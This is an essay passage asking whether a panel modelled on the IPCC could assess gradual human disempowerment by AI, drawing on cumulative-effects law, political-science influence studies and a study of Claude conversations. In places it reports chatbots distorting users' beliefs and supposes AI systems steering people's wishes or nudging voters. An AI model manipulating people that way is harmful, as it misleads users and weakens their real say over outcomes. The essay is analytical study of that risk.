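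Some of the IPCC's own authors now doubt its purpose more than its accuracy. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine of them between October 2024 and January 2025, and they describe an organisation in an "identity crisis". The first report had the clear purpose of establishing whether people were warming the planet and whether governments needed to act together. Later authors confirmed the answer with growing certainty, but action still lagged behind knowledge. In 2022, Bruce Glavovic and two colleagues had gone further and argued that scientists should stop producing such assessments until governments acted on the existing ones. Nine interviews are thin evidence, and the group leaned towards senior men from the physical sciences, as Bremer and Wagner acknowledge. Still, four of the nine had worked on all six reports, so unfamiliarity with the work doesn't explain their doubts.

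### The fight over the seventh report

Since January 2024, the member governments have failed six times in a row to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh report. The climate news site Carbon Brief called the deadlock unprecedented in the panel's history after the fourth failure, in Lima in October 2025 (*Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*, 2025). The governments failed again in Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. The dispute is about the *global stocktake*, the review of collective progress that countries carry out under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028.

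Many developed countries want all three volumes finished in 2028, in time for the stocktake, and so do the small island states and the least developed countries. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want longer. They argue, as Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports, that haste would harm the science, overload reviewers and shut out countries with few experts. By October 2026 delegates in Addis Ababa had narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

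| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The case for more time is stronger than its critics admit. The IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, so a volume due in May 2028 gives them 33 months, compared with about 40 for the 2021 volume, which the pandemic delayed. The stocktake's technical phase also ends in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver only the physical science before then. But the Netherlands told the March session that reports that missed the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. Many of the countries with the smallest delegations also want the earlier dates, which weakens the capacity argument. Saudi Arabia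 and Russia are large oil exporters and have an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new volume on cutting emissions, though that does not explain Kenya's position.

The Addis Ababa session ended without a timetable or a budget. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The governments met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, but they postponed the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

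Skea warned in April that the volumes could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the timetable before the end of 2026. By that reckoning, the countries that wanted more time have already gained much of the extra time they asked for, without persuading the others. Because the panel decides by consensus, a government that prefers delay can get it by continuing to disagree.

The quarrel has spread to matters that used to be routine. At the March session, governments could not approve the minutes of their last three meetings because Germany and France wanted the minutes to name who had argued for what and Saudi Arabia did not. The IPCC's trust fund is also on track to run out by 2028, just as the most expensive part of the cycle begins.

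### The United States steps away

The United States has been the IPCC's largest funder, contributing about $67 million, or 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. It paid nothing in 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from the panel as soon as possible, in the memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026).

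The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government that wants to leave stops attending, paying and nominating authors. The United States began to do this in 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988 and then missed another. NASA also ended the contract for the support staff of the working group on cutting emissions. American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* counts 55 authors at US institutions across the three volumes, and universities and philanthropists are raising money for their travel.

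A large country's departure can therefore harm the political agreement more than the science. If the United States does not help approve the next summaries, it can later say that it never agreed to them. It may also return, as it did after cutting its contributions in 2017.

### What a younger field could copy

A new panel could adopt many of these procedures in its first year. Even if little is known about its subject, it could elect a bureau, invite nominations for authors, require authors to answer reviewers in writing and publish a conflict-of-interest policy. The confidence scale also works when there are few studies, because authors can write "low confidence" and explain why.

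Probabilities such as "very likely" are harder for other panels to copy when they rest on attribution. Hasselmann's method needs a long series of measurements, a prediction of what each cause would do, and an estimate of how much the measured quantity varies by itself. The 1990 report drew on far fewer studies than later reports, but it had thermometer readings going back to the mid-nineteenth century and carbon dioxide measurements from 1958. Nobody disputed that temperature should be measured, or that the unit should be degrees. The growing certainty between 1995 and 2021 is meaningful because each report assessed the same quantity. If a panel redefined its index with every report, readers could not tell whether a stronger word reflected a change in the world or a change in the definition.

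Line-by-line approval also depends on good measurements. Delegates in Madrid could bargain over an adjective because the data supported more than one. If a subject had no agreed data, delegates could bargain over nearly everything, and the summary would record what governments found tolerable. A panel on a new subject would do better to publish under its authors' names alone until it has measurements that limit what governments can dispute, and then ask them for approval.

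## Cumulative-effects assessment and the problem of many small decisions

The IPCC assesses climate change for the whole planet but does not approve individual projects such as power stations. Officials who grant permits for roads, wells and housing estates have real power over each project but seldom see the total effect. Environmental agencies developed cumulative-effects assessment to deal with this problem. Gradual disempowerment would also come in steps that look harmless one at a time, so the method is the nearest existing model for how a panel might add them up.

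The standard definition of cumulative impact comes from the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, wrote rules for these studies that defined a project's cumulative impact as its own effect added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010).

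### Decisions that nobody made

The ecologist William Odum gave the classic account of how such harm comes about. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland as landowners and local officials converted hundreds of small tracts. Nobody planned the overall loss, and no one asked the public whether it wanted to keep the marshes. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) also describes similar harm to the Florida Everglades from canals, roads and retirement villages added one at a time.

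Odum took the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep the service, but together they ended it by choosing, trip after trip, to drive, fly or take the bus.

Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes, but he offers no survey. In the Ithaca case, the small decisions may have led to a result residents didn't want, or residents may have liked having a train but not enough to ride it. Adding up small decisions shows how much has changed, but somebody has to ask people about the total change as a single question to find out whether they accept it.

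### How an assessor adds up the effects

An assessor first chooses what to protect, such as a herd of caribou in northern Canada. The assessor then sets boundaries, which should follow the herd's range rather than the site of one gas well, and fixes a *baseline*, the earlier state against which to measure change. Next, the assessor adds up every road, well and logged area already in the range, those under construction, and those that companies are likely to build, and compares the result with a *threshold*, a level of change beyond which harm is unacceptable or hard to reverse. An official decides on the new well only after this comparison.

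Canada's environment ministry advises keeping at least 65 per cent of a caribou range undisturbed, which gives the local herd a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. It is up to governments to decide whether that chance is high enough, and one that cared more about caribou could ask for an 80 per cent chance and permit fewer wells.

Choices at every step of a cumulative-effects assessment can hide the total effect. If the assessor draws the boundary around a whole province, the ruin of one valley barely changes the result. If the assessor counts only projects that already have permits, the assessment leaves out the next ten years of growth. The baseline is the easiest choice to get wrong.

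### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new AI deployment in a country takes over 1 per cent of the decisions that people there still make. After *n* deployments, the share left to people is:

*human share = (0.99)ⁿ*

If each deployment took over 1 per cent of the decisions people still made, people would make about 90 per cent of the original decisions after 10 deployments, half after 69, and 37 per cent after 100. A regulator that correctly applied a rule of approving any deployment that took less than 5 per cent would approve all 100.

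Adding up each year's deployments doesn't help if the count starts afresh every January. With four deployments a year, people lose 3.9 per cent of their remaining decisions annually, which is also below the limit:

| End of year | Deployments so far | Human share | Loss since January | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 81.8% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 24 | 78.6% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
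| 10 | 40 | 66.9% | 3.9% | 33.1% |
| 25 | 100 | 36.6% | 3.9% | 63.4% |

An assessor who allows a total loss of 20 per cent from the original baseline would raise the alarm in the sixth year, when people still make nearly four-fifths of the decisions, but one who resets the baseline every year would never raise it.

The later deployments also look less harmful than the early ones. The hundredth takes only 0.37 per cent of the decisions that people originally made. If a regulator refused it, the company could fairly complain that each of the 99 earlier deployments had taken more.

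Real deployments would differ in size, and some would create new decisions for people to make. A share of decisions is a crude measure of human influence, since a decision to issue a parking fine matters less than a decision to go to war. But the two failures in the example, judging each step alone and resetting the baseline, don't depend on the exact numbers.

A baseline can shift without anyone acting in bad faith. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody's comparison covered the full decline over a century. Similarly, staff who join a welfare office after it has automated its decisions will have no memory of how it worked before.

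### A poor record, project by project

Canada has required cumulative-effects assessment in federal project reviews since the 1990s. Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig reviewed the results in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006) and concluded that the practice might be doing more harm than good.

Duinker and Greig thought the main mistake was to tie cumulative-effects assessment to individual projects. The company that wants a permit pays for the study, and its consultants aim to win approval, not to find out how much development a region can bear. They know little about other companies' plans and have no power over them. Scientists also knew too little about ecological thresholds, so assessors often had no limit to compare the total effect with. An assessor can therefore nearly always report truthfully that one more project adds very little, even if the region can't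 bear the total. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions instead.

More experience has not solved the problem. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2017), Melissa Foley and colleagues compared practice in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand, which have some of the most developed environmental laws in the world. Practitioners there still disagreed about what counts as an impact, so they chose different baselines, boundaries and tests of significance. As a result, two careful assessors could reach different estimates of the total effect on the same coast.

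### The United States drops the requirement

American rules on cumulative effects have changed with the presidency. In 2020, under President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality repealed its 1978 definition and instructed agencies generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or came at the end of a long causal chain (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The Biden administration restored the old approach with the council's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022), which took effect that May.

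In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order under which the Council on Environmental Quality had issued binding rules. The council decided that it probably had no power to issue such rules without the order, and it withdrew all its NEPA rules that February. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal a year later, despite about 108,000 public comments, most of them form letters. A requirement that had guided federal agencies for most of five decades depended on an order that a later president could revoke. An assessment panel that rested only on an executive order would be just as easy to abolish.

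The courts moved in the same direction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator's environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages and covered the line in detail, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling that the railway would encourage or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. A lower court had thrown out the approval for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, though three justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, particularly when it has no authority over them. It also held that judges should defer to an agency's choice of how far its study should extend.

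The justices had a reasonable complaint. The regulator approved the line in December 2021, and construction had not started when the Court ruled in May 2025. Opponents of wind and solar farms had used the same law against those projects. A railway regulator also cannot refuse permission for an oil well, so it could do little with a forecast of the damage from drilling.

The majority assumed, however, that other agencies would examine the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, call this assumption a myth. Most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, so each agency can say that the total is someone else's responsibility. The Interior Department relied on the ruling within days, when it approved the expansion of a coal mine in Montana. It said it did not have to analyse the effects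 of burning the coal because it had no control over combustion.

I think the ruling makes more sense as a view about *who* should add up the effects than as a view that nobody should.

A railway regulator is badly placed to forecast emissions in Louisiana. Duinker and Greig reached much the same conclusion from the environmental side, arguing that a single project's study is the wrong place to add up the effects of many projects. Both arguments favour a body that is separate from any one project, such as an assessment panel. The United States has dropped the duty to assess cumulative effects without giving the work to such a body.

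Each federal agency now follows its own procedures, and Congress has been considering further changes to the law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under guidance from September 2025, summarised in Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", though they may look further. Even when the requirement was at its strongest, NEPA allowed an agency to approve a project after honestly describing severe cumulative damage.

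### Yahey v British Columbia

A Canadian case shows what can happen when the law limits the total effect of many decisions. The Blueberry River First Nations live in a territory of about 38,000 square kilometres in north-eastern British Columbia. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The Crown promised that they would be as free to hunt, trap and fish as if they had never signed, but it kept the power to "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging.

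Over the following decades the province authorised wells, pipelines, roads, logging and dams across the territory. Blueberry sued in 2015, claiming that all the projects together had broken the treaty, not that any single one had. Before trial, it asked the court to halt the sale of 15 timber licences. A judge refused, partly because dealing with the matter project by project would not serve the public interest. A broader request failed in 2017.

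The trial took 160 days and led to a 512-page judgment, according to the law firm Torys (2021). Much of the argument concerned a map of disturbances in Blueberry's territory. Separate provincial departments kept the records of roads, wells and logging, so anyone counting roads had to search every dataset without knowing whether some were missing or overlapped. Around 2017 the province hired a consultancy to combine the datasets, working with several First Nations. A technician then drew a 250-metre margin around every disturbance in the territory and found that the margins covered 85 per cent of it. Margins of 500 metres covered 91 per cent.

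The 85 per cent figure includes land within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, not just land that industry had cleared. A road ten metres wide and one kilometre long occupies one hectare, but counts as 51 with the 250-metre margin on each side. The province objected that the map exaggerated the damage and that people can still hunt in a logged area. Justice Emily Burke accepted the map as reliable, not least because the province's own witnesses had called it the best data available. She also weighed evidence on caribou, moose and other wildlife, and testimony from Blueberry members about where they could still hunt.

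The province also argued that it was already managing cumulative effects. But its auditor general had found in 2015 that the forests ministry lacked the powers to do so and that few thresholds existed. In 2016 the province adopted a framework for assessing four things it wanted to protect: forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. By the summer of 2020 it had finished only the grizzly bear assessment, which a senior forestry official found hard to use when setting a logging quota. The framework contained no thresholds and created no legal duties, as the head of the oil and gas regulator told staff in 2017. The group West Coast Environmental Law (2021) described the province's approach as fragmented, unaccountable, unenforceable and slow.

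In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for Blueberry. The province had argued that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful rights remained. Burke held that significantly reducing people's ability to exercise their rights was enough, and that the combined development had done so. She declared that the province could not continue to authorise activities that breached the treaty, but suspended the declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate enforceable ways to manage the cumulative effects. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021), in *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard*, note that no court had previously found that the cumulative effects of multiple projects infringed a treaty.

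The province did not appeal. In January 2023 it signed an agreement with Blueberry that reduced logging, set up a C$200 million fund to restore land, and capped new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year, about 0.02 per cent of the territory. These limits were real, but they came more than a decade after Blueberry began raising its concerns, and an old forest takes far longer than that to grow back.

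### A right, a map and a court

British Columbia had assessments before 2021, but they did little to change how officials acted. The *Yahey* decision did change it, because the Blueberry River First Nations held a constitutional right, could show the cumulative effects on a map, and could take the province to a court that could bind it.

Because of the treaty right, Burke never had to decide what percentage of disturbance was too much. She could ask whether people were still able to live by hunting, trapping and fishing. Human influence has no equally direct protection. EU data protection law gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to avoid fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, but an office can respect that right in every case and still automate most of its work. International human rights law comes closer, because it protects taking part in public affairs. Germany's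 constitutional court went further in its 2009 ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. It held that the right to vote would lose its substance if parliament transferred too many powers to the EU, and that national politics must keep enough room to shape economic, cultural and social life. A lawyer could try to extend that reasoning to powers that pass to AI systems. But the German case concerned a treaty that parliament had approved openly, and a gradual transfer through thousands of software contracts would be much harder to challenge.

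A panel could supply the map. Several governments already publish lists of the AI systems they use, and US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024. But these lists are like British Columbia's scattered records of roads. They don't show how much of an institution's work the systems together now decide, and they leave out private companies. A panel could combine such records, set a baseline and keep to it. It would do well to follow British Columbia's method, in which both sides agreed on the data before they knew the total. The province found it hard to disown figures that its own officials had helped produce.

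Going to court would be harder. Blueberry was a distinct group with its own loss, whereas a general decline in human influence would affect nearly everyone, and courts in many countries reject claims over injuries shared by the whole public. Blueberry also had a single defendant, because the province had authorised the projects. A case like *Yahey* is therefore easiest to imagine against a government that automates its own welfare offices, tax authority and courts. A private insurer needs no permit to replace its claims department with an AI system. Nobody has authorised the combined effect of such decisions, and a legislature would have to create a limit before any court could enforce it.

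## Whether human influence can be assessed

A panel could count every decision that AI systems have taken over, as in the example of the 100 deployments, and still not know whether people had lost influence. Lifts used to have operators and now run automatically, but passengers still choose the floor. By contrast, if a ministry employed a thousand clerks to type in whatever an AI system outputs, the clerks would decide nothing even though they did all the work.

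Human influence over an outcome is the degree to which the outcome would change if people's wishes changed:

*influence = change in the outcome ÷ change in people's wishes, with everything else held constant*

Suppose public support for building social housing rises by 10 percentage points, and the chance that parliament funds it rises by 6 points as a result. The public's influence on that decision is then 0.6. If the chance stays the same, the public's influence is zero, even if people are pleased with the housing they get.

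*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical study of how a person can lose power to an AI adviser, likewise requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck". Under this requirement, getting everything one wants from a benevolent system that ignores one's input counts as luck rather than power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead treats power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. This suits a whole society less well than it suits the design of a single AI system, whose builders want to know what its users will be able to do. Residents of a rich city run by AI could attain many private goals, such as studying, travelling and starting businesses, but have no say in how the city was run. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

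### Four hard cases

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which politicians keep their formal authority but ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. A parliament in that position might pass 200 AI-drafted bills in a year without changing a word. Its power to reject them wouldn't show that it had influence. British monarchs can still refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and few people would say this gives them influence over legislation. The unchanged bills could mean that the system drafts what voters want and members would reject anything else, or that members would pass whatever it drafted. To tell which is true, an assessor has to find out what would happen if voters wanted something different.

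A claim about human influence has to name the outcome being influenced. On a long flight, the autopilot does most of the flying but the pilots choose where to land, so they have nearly complete influence over the destination and very little over each small movement of the rudder. The claim also has to take skill into account. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew had full authority over the aircraft, but they stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

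The managers of a firm may follow a system's advice even when they can no longer judge it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* treats an adviser whom people always obey as having the same power as one who acts directly, so signing each decision gives the managers no power. They may still influence the outcome through their instructions, for example if they tell the system to put jobs ahead of profits and its advice changes accordingly. The managers can't check whether the system did as they asked, but an outside assessor could, by giving it opposite instructions on the same business problem and comparing the results.

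Delegation that people can revoke takes away much less influence than delegation they can't. A city that hires an AI company to run its buses might be able to cancel with a month's notice. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to a private company for 75 years, and it has to compensate the company when it takes meters out of service. Voters there can still change their minds about parking, but acting on that costs them money. Even a much shorter contract with an AI company could be hard to leave if everyone who knew how to do the work had gone. An assessor would therefore have to measure people's influence over who decides in ten years as well as their influence over this year's decisions.

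The definition does not specify whose wishes count. In a dictatorship, outcomes may depend almost entirely on what one person wants. A single figure for "human influence" would still be high there, so an assessment has to report influence separately for each group.

### Sixty years of trying to measure influence

Political scientists have studied this kind of influence since at least the 1960s. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and a team of researchers had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups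 and checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did in 588 cases, about a third.

Gilens and Page then estimated how strongly policy followed each group's preferences, first one group at a time and then all together. A higher number means a stronger relationship:

| Whose preferences | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
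| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model, average citizens seem to influence policy until the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups are included, and then that influence almost disappears. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they favour, but only because richer Americans favour them too. Gilens has defended this distinction between influencing policy and merely agreeing with it in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Political Science Now).

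Critics have focused on how similar the two income groups' preferences are. The correlation between them is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, which makes it hard to tell which group is influencing policy. Bashir (2015) looked at the 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides and found that middle-income people got their way 47 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because a group can get what it wants without having influenced the outcome. Middle-income people more often wanted to leave things as they were, which is what usually happens.

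Bashir also ran a simulation in which average citizens had substantial influence, and Gilens and Page's method still estimated their influence as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Elkjær and Klitgaard note in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* that Gilens rejected this criticism. He had good reason to, because the simulation kept only about one in twenty of the artificial datasets it generated, and the ones it kept understated average citizens' influence. When all the datasets are included and another processing step is removed, the near-zero result appears less than 1 per cent of the time.

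A more serious criticism came in May 2026. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at questions on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, which seems the obvious way to see who wins. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice can hide influence that exists. Here is an invented example with 200 proposals:

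| | Few poor people in favour | Many poor people in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the rich like more | 27 of 90 pass (30%) | 5 of 10 pass (50%) |
| Proposals the poor like more | 1 of 10 passes (10%) | 27 of 90 pass (30%) |
| All proposals | 28 of 100 pass (28%) | 32 of 100 pass (32%) |

In each of the first two rows, strong support from the poor raises a proposal's chances by 20 points. In the combined row it raises them by only 4, because most of the proposals with strong support from the poor are of the type that rarely passes. This is Simpson's paradox. Enns found that the same method, applied to other groups, implies that US policy ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades, which is hard to believe.

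Enns's simulations produced similar estimates whether policy followed the poor, the rich or both. The data therefore can't show whether the poor have as much influence as the rich, and Enns does not conclude that they do. He found that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole at least as closely as it follows the positions of business groups.

Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of several countries. Taken together, the estimates suggest that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely. The size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical model. It is larger when researchers put several income groups into one model than when they model each group separately.

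These researchers had unusually good data: thousands of people's answers to specific questions, and a public record of what the government did next. They still disagree about whether the average American has almost no influence over national policy or a good deal. AI will make influence harder to assess, because a system designed to please people will produce outcomes that match their wishes. No one will be able to tell from records of those outcomes what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

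Experiments can give a panel better evidence of human influence than correlations can. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico on a spending proposal and sent the local results to randomly chosen state legislators. Those legislators were more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wished. Researchers could test AI-run public offices in a similar way, for instance by changing a policy instruction in some offices and checking whether decisions there change too.

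### What an assessment would need

An assessment of human influence needs an agreed variable, a baseline, a way to attribute change to AI, and a threshold. Kulveit and co-authors provide a starting list of variables in *Gradual Disempowerment*:

| Area | Proposed measures | What they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises | AI's share of activity |
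| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that people made; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | AI's share of activity, and people's exposure to it |
| State | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security | Whether people can follow the law, and AI's share of the work |
| State | How effectively traditional democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Influence |

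Only the last row measures influence directly. The shares are easier to collect, and they could give early warning if influence falls as AI takes over more work. But a panel would have to find out whether it does fall, and a panel that used AI's share of GDP to measure lost influence would be assuming its conclusion. Kulveit and co-authors list how to distinguish helpful augmentation of people from the displacement of their influence as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

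They also admit that many of these systems have no external reference points. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer against melting ice, but nobody has an economy known to serve people perfectly, or to ignore them, against which to check a measure of human influence. A panel can partly avoid this problem by measuring change rather than absolute levels, as long as it keeps using the same instrument.

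Assessing whether AI reduces human influence requires a baseline, and the dispute over Gilens and Page shows why choosing one would be awkward. If they are right, the average American had almost no independent influence over national policy before AI arrived, so AI can hardly reduce it, and a panel would have to look for losses among elites or in other parts of life. If average citizens had substantial influence, they have much more to lose. A panel would also have to start soon. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to figures that Sharma and colleagues cite, so a survey that begins in 2027 will already include some of AI's effects.

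Attribution means separating the effect of AI from the effects of lobbying, party loyalty, concentrated ownership and everything else that weakens the link between what people want and what they get. A researcher could compare places that adopted AI early with places that adopted it late. Suppose influence over council services falls from 0.60 to 0.45 in towns that automate them and from 0.60 to 0.55 in towns that don't. If influence would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, AI accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 fall.

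Councils that automated and councils that did not might have changed differently even without AI, since a council that automates is often one that has run out of money and staff. The comparison may also understate the effect. Kulveit and co-authors describe losses of human influence spreading from one system to another, so AI could reduce people's influence even in towns that never bought it, through national politics or the media. Once every council has automated, there will be no unautomated councils left for comparison. Climate scientists faced a similar problem, having only one planet, but they could use physics to calculate what would have happened without the added greenhouse gases. Social scientists have no model of society anywhere near as reliable.

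The threshold is the least developed part. Kulveit and co-authors list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as another open question, and nobody can locate these points by watching many societies cross them. A more practical threshold would be the point at which people can no longer take a task back from AI. An agency could test this by having its staff handle part of the caseload without AI for a week each year and recording their errors.

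A panel that began work now could therefore report findings about particular institutions, probably with low confidence at first. If researchers did the studies, it could report, for example, that automated welfare offices in several countries respond more slowly to changes in elected governments' policy. It has no prospect yet of a finding about society as a whole comparable to the IPCC's 1995 statement that human influence on climate was "discernible". The second premise, that a panel can establish whether the loss is happening, is plausible for single institutions but unproven for anything larger.

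### What chatbot conversations can reveal

A panel could already use the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. It covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read them. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard for a four-step scale.

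The study found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, a rate that would mean 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, a user had acted on the assistant's advice or sent a message it drafted and appeared to regret it. These are probably underestimates, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

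Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic describes Claude's influence on users' personal lives as helpful in the vast majority of cases. The company makes Claude and so has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the low rates are consistent with it.

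A panel could not add up such figures about individuals to get a finding about society. Sharma and colleagues measured whether people hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values, and someone can do both in a country where they have no say. Sharma and colleagues state that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual-level harm.

If ten million voters used AI to write to their representatives, every letter might express its sender's view better than the sender could have. The representatives couldn't read ten million letters, so they might have another AI system summarise them, and soon stop reading letters at all. The voters would then have less influence than before, even though a study of their conversations with the AI would find ten million satisfied users.

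If chatbots mislead a thousand people in a thousand different directions, the errors may largely cancel out in an election, but a slight push on everyone in the same direction would not. In a two-party race with ten million voters, persuading one voter in a hundred to switch to the same party changes the margin by 200,000 votes. A scale that rates conversations one at a time is poorly suited to detecting this, because each conversation might look harmless.

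Sharma and colleagues propose a link between individuals and society. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working without them, and if the assistants distort what their users produce, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to compare what people produced with the assistants to what they had wanted, and the study did not cover that.

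### Is influence a value judgement?

Sceptics can object that influence, unlike temperature, isn't a scientific quantity, because whether people have enough say over their lives depends on what one thinks they are owed. A libertarian may care most about control over one's own money, and a trade unionist about control over working conditions. If a panel of experts chose between them, it would be making a political judgement and presenting it as science.

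The usual reply is that climate assessment faces the same difficulty and deals with it by dividing the work between scientists and governments. The UN climate convention of 1992 commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate what 2°C of warming would do to coral reefs and harvests, but they can't calculate how much damage is acceptable, and the IPCC leaves that judgment to governments. A panel on human influence could likewise report that a town's residents have less effect on its budget than they did ten years ago, and leave voters to decide whether that is acceptable.

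This reply addresses the threshold but does not fully address the variable being measured. To measure human influence, researchers have to choose which outcomes matter and whose wishes count, whereas climate scientists could measure temperature without first settling a moral question.

Official statistics routinely depend on such choices. An inflation index usually weights goods by how much households spend on them, so it reflects the shopping of the rich more than that of the poor. Under the international definition of employment, a person who did one hour of paid work in a week counts as employed. People argue about these conventions, but two statisticians who apply the same convention to the same data get the same answer.

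Climate science also has a few conventions of this kind. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and more than 80 times as much over 20. Which figure to use depends partly on how much one cares about the near future, and the IPCC publishes both. A panel on human influence could similarly report influence over wages, laws and public services separately, for different groups of people, without combining the results into one index. The libertarian and the trade unionist could then each find the results they care about in the same report.

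Wishes that AI has changed are much harder to deal with. If a system persuades people to want what it was going to do anyway, outcomes will match their wishes perfectly. Sharma and colleagues met a small version of this problem because their definition of disempowerment depends on a person's authentic values. They could not observe those values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with an AI system moves someone's opinion, and whether the person still holds the new opinion a month later after hearing the other side, but no experiment can establish whether that opinion is really the person's own. People also change their minds under the influence of teachers, friends and newspapers, and mostly regard the new opinions as their own.

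## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC for artificial intelligence. Its 40 members published their first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after they first met. Their mandate is broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, but so far they have addressed it only piecemeal.
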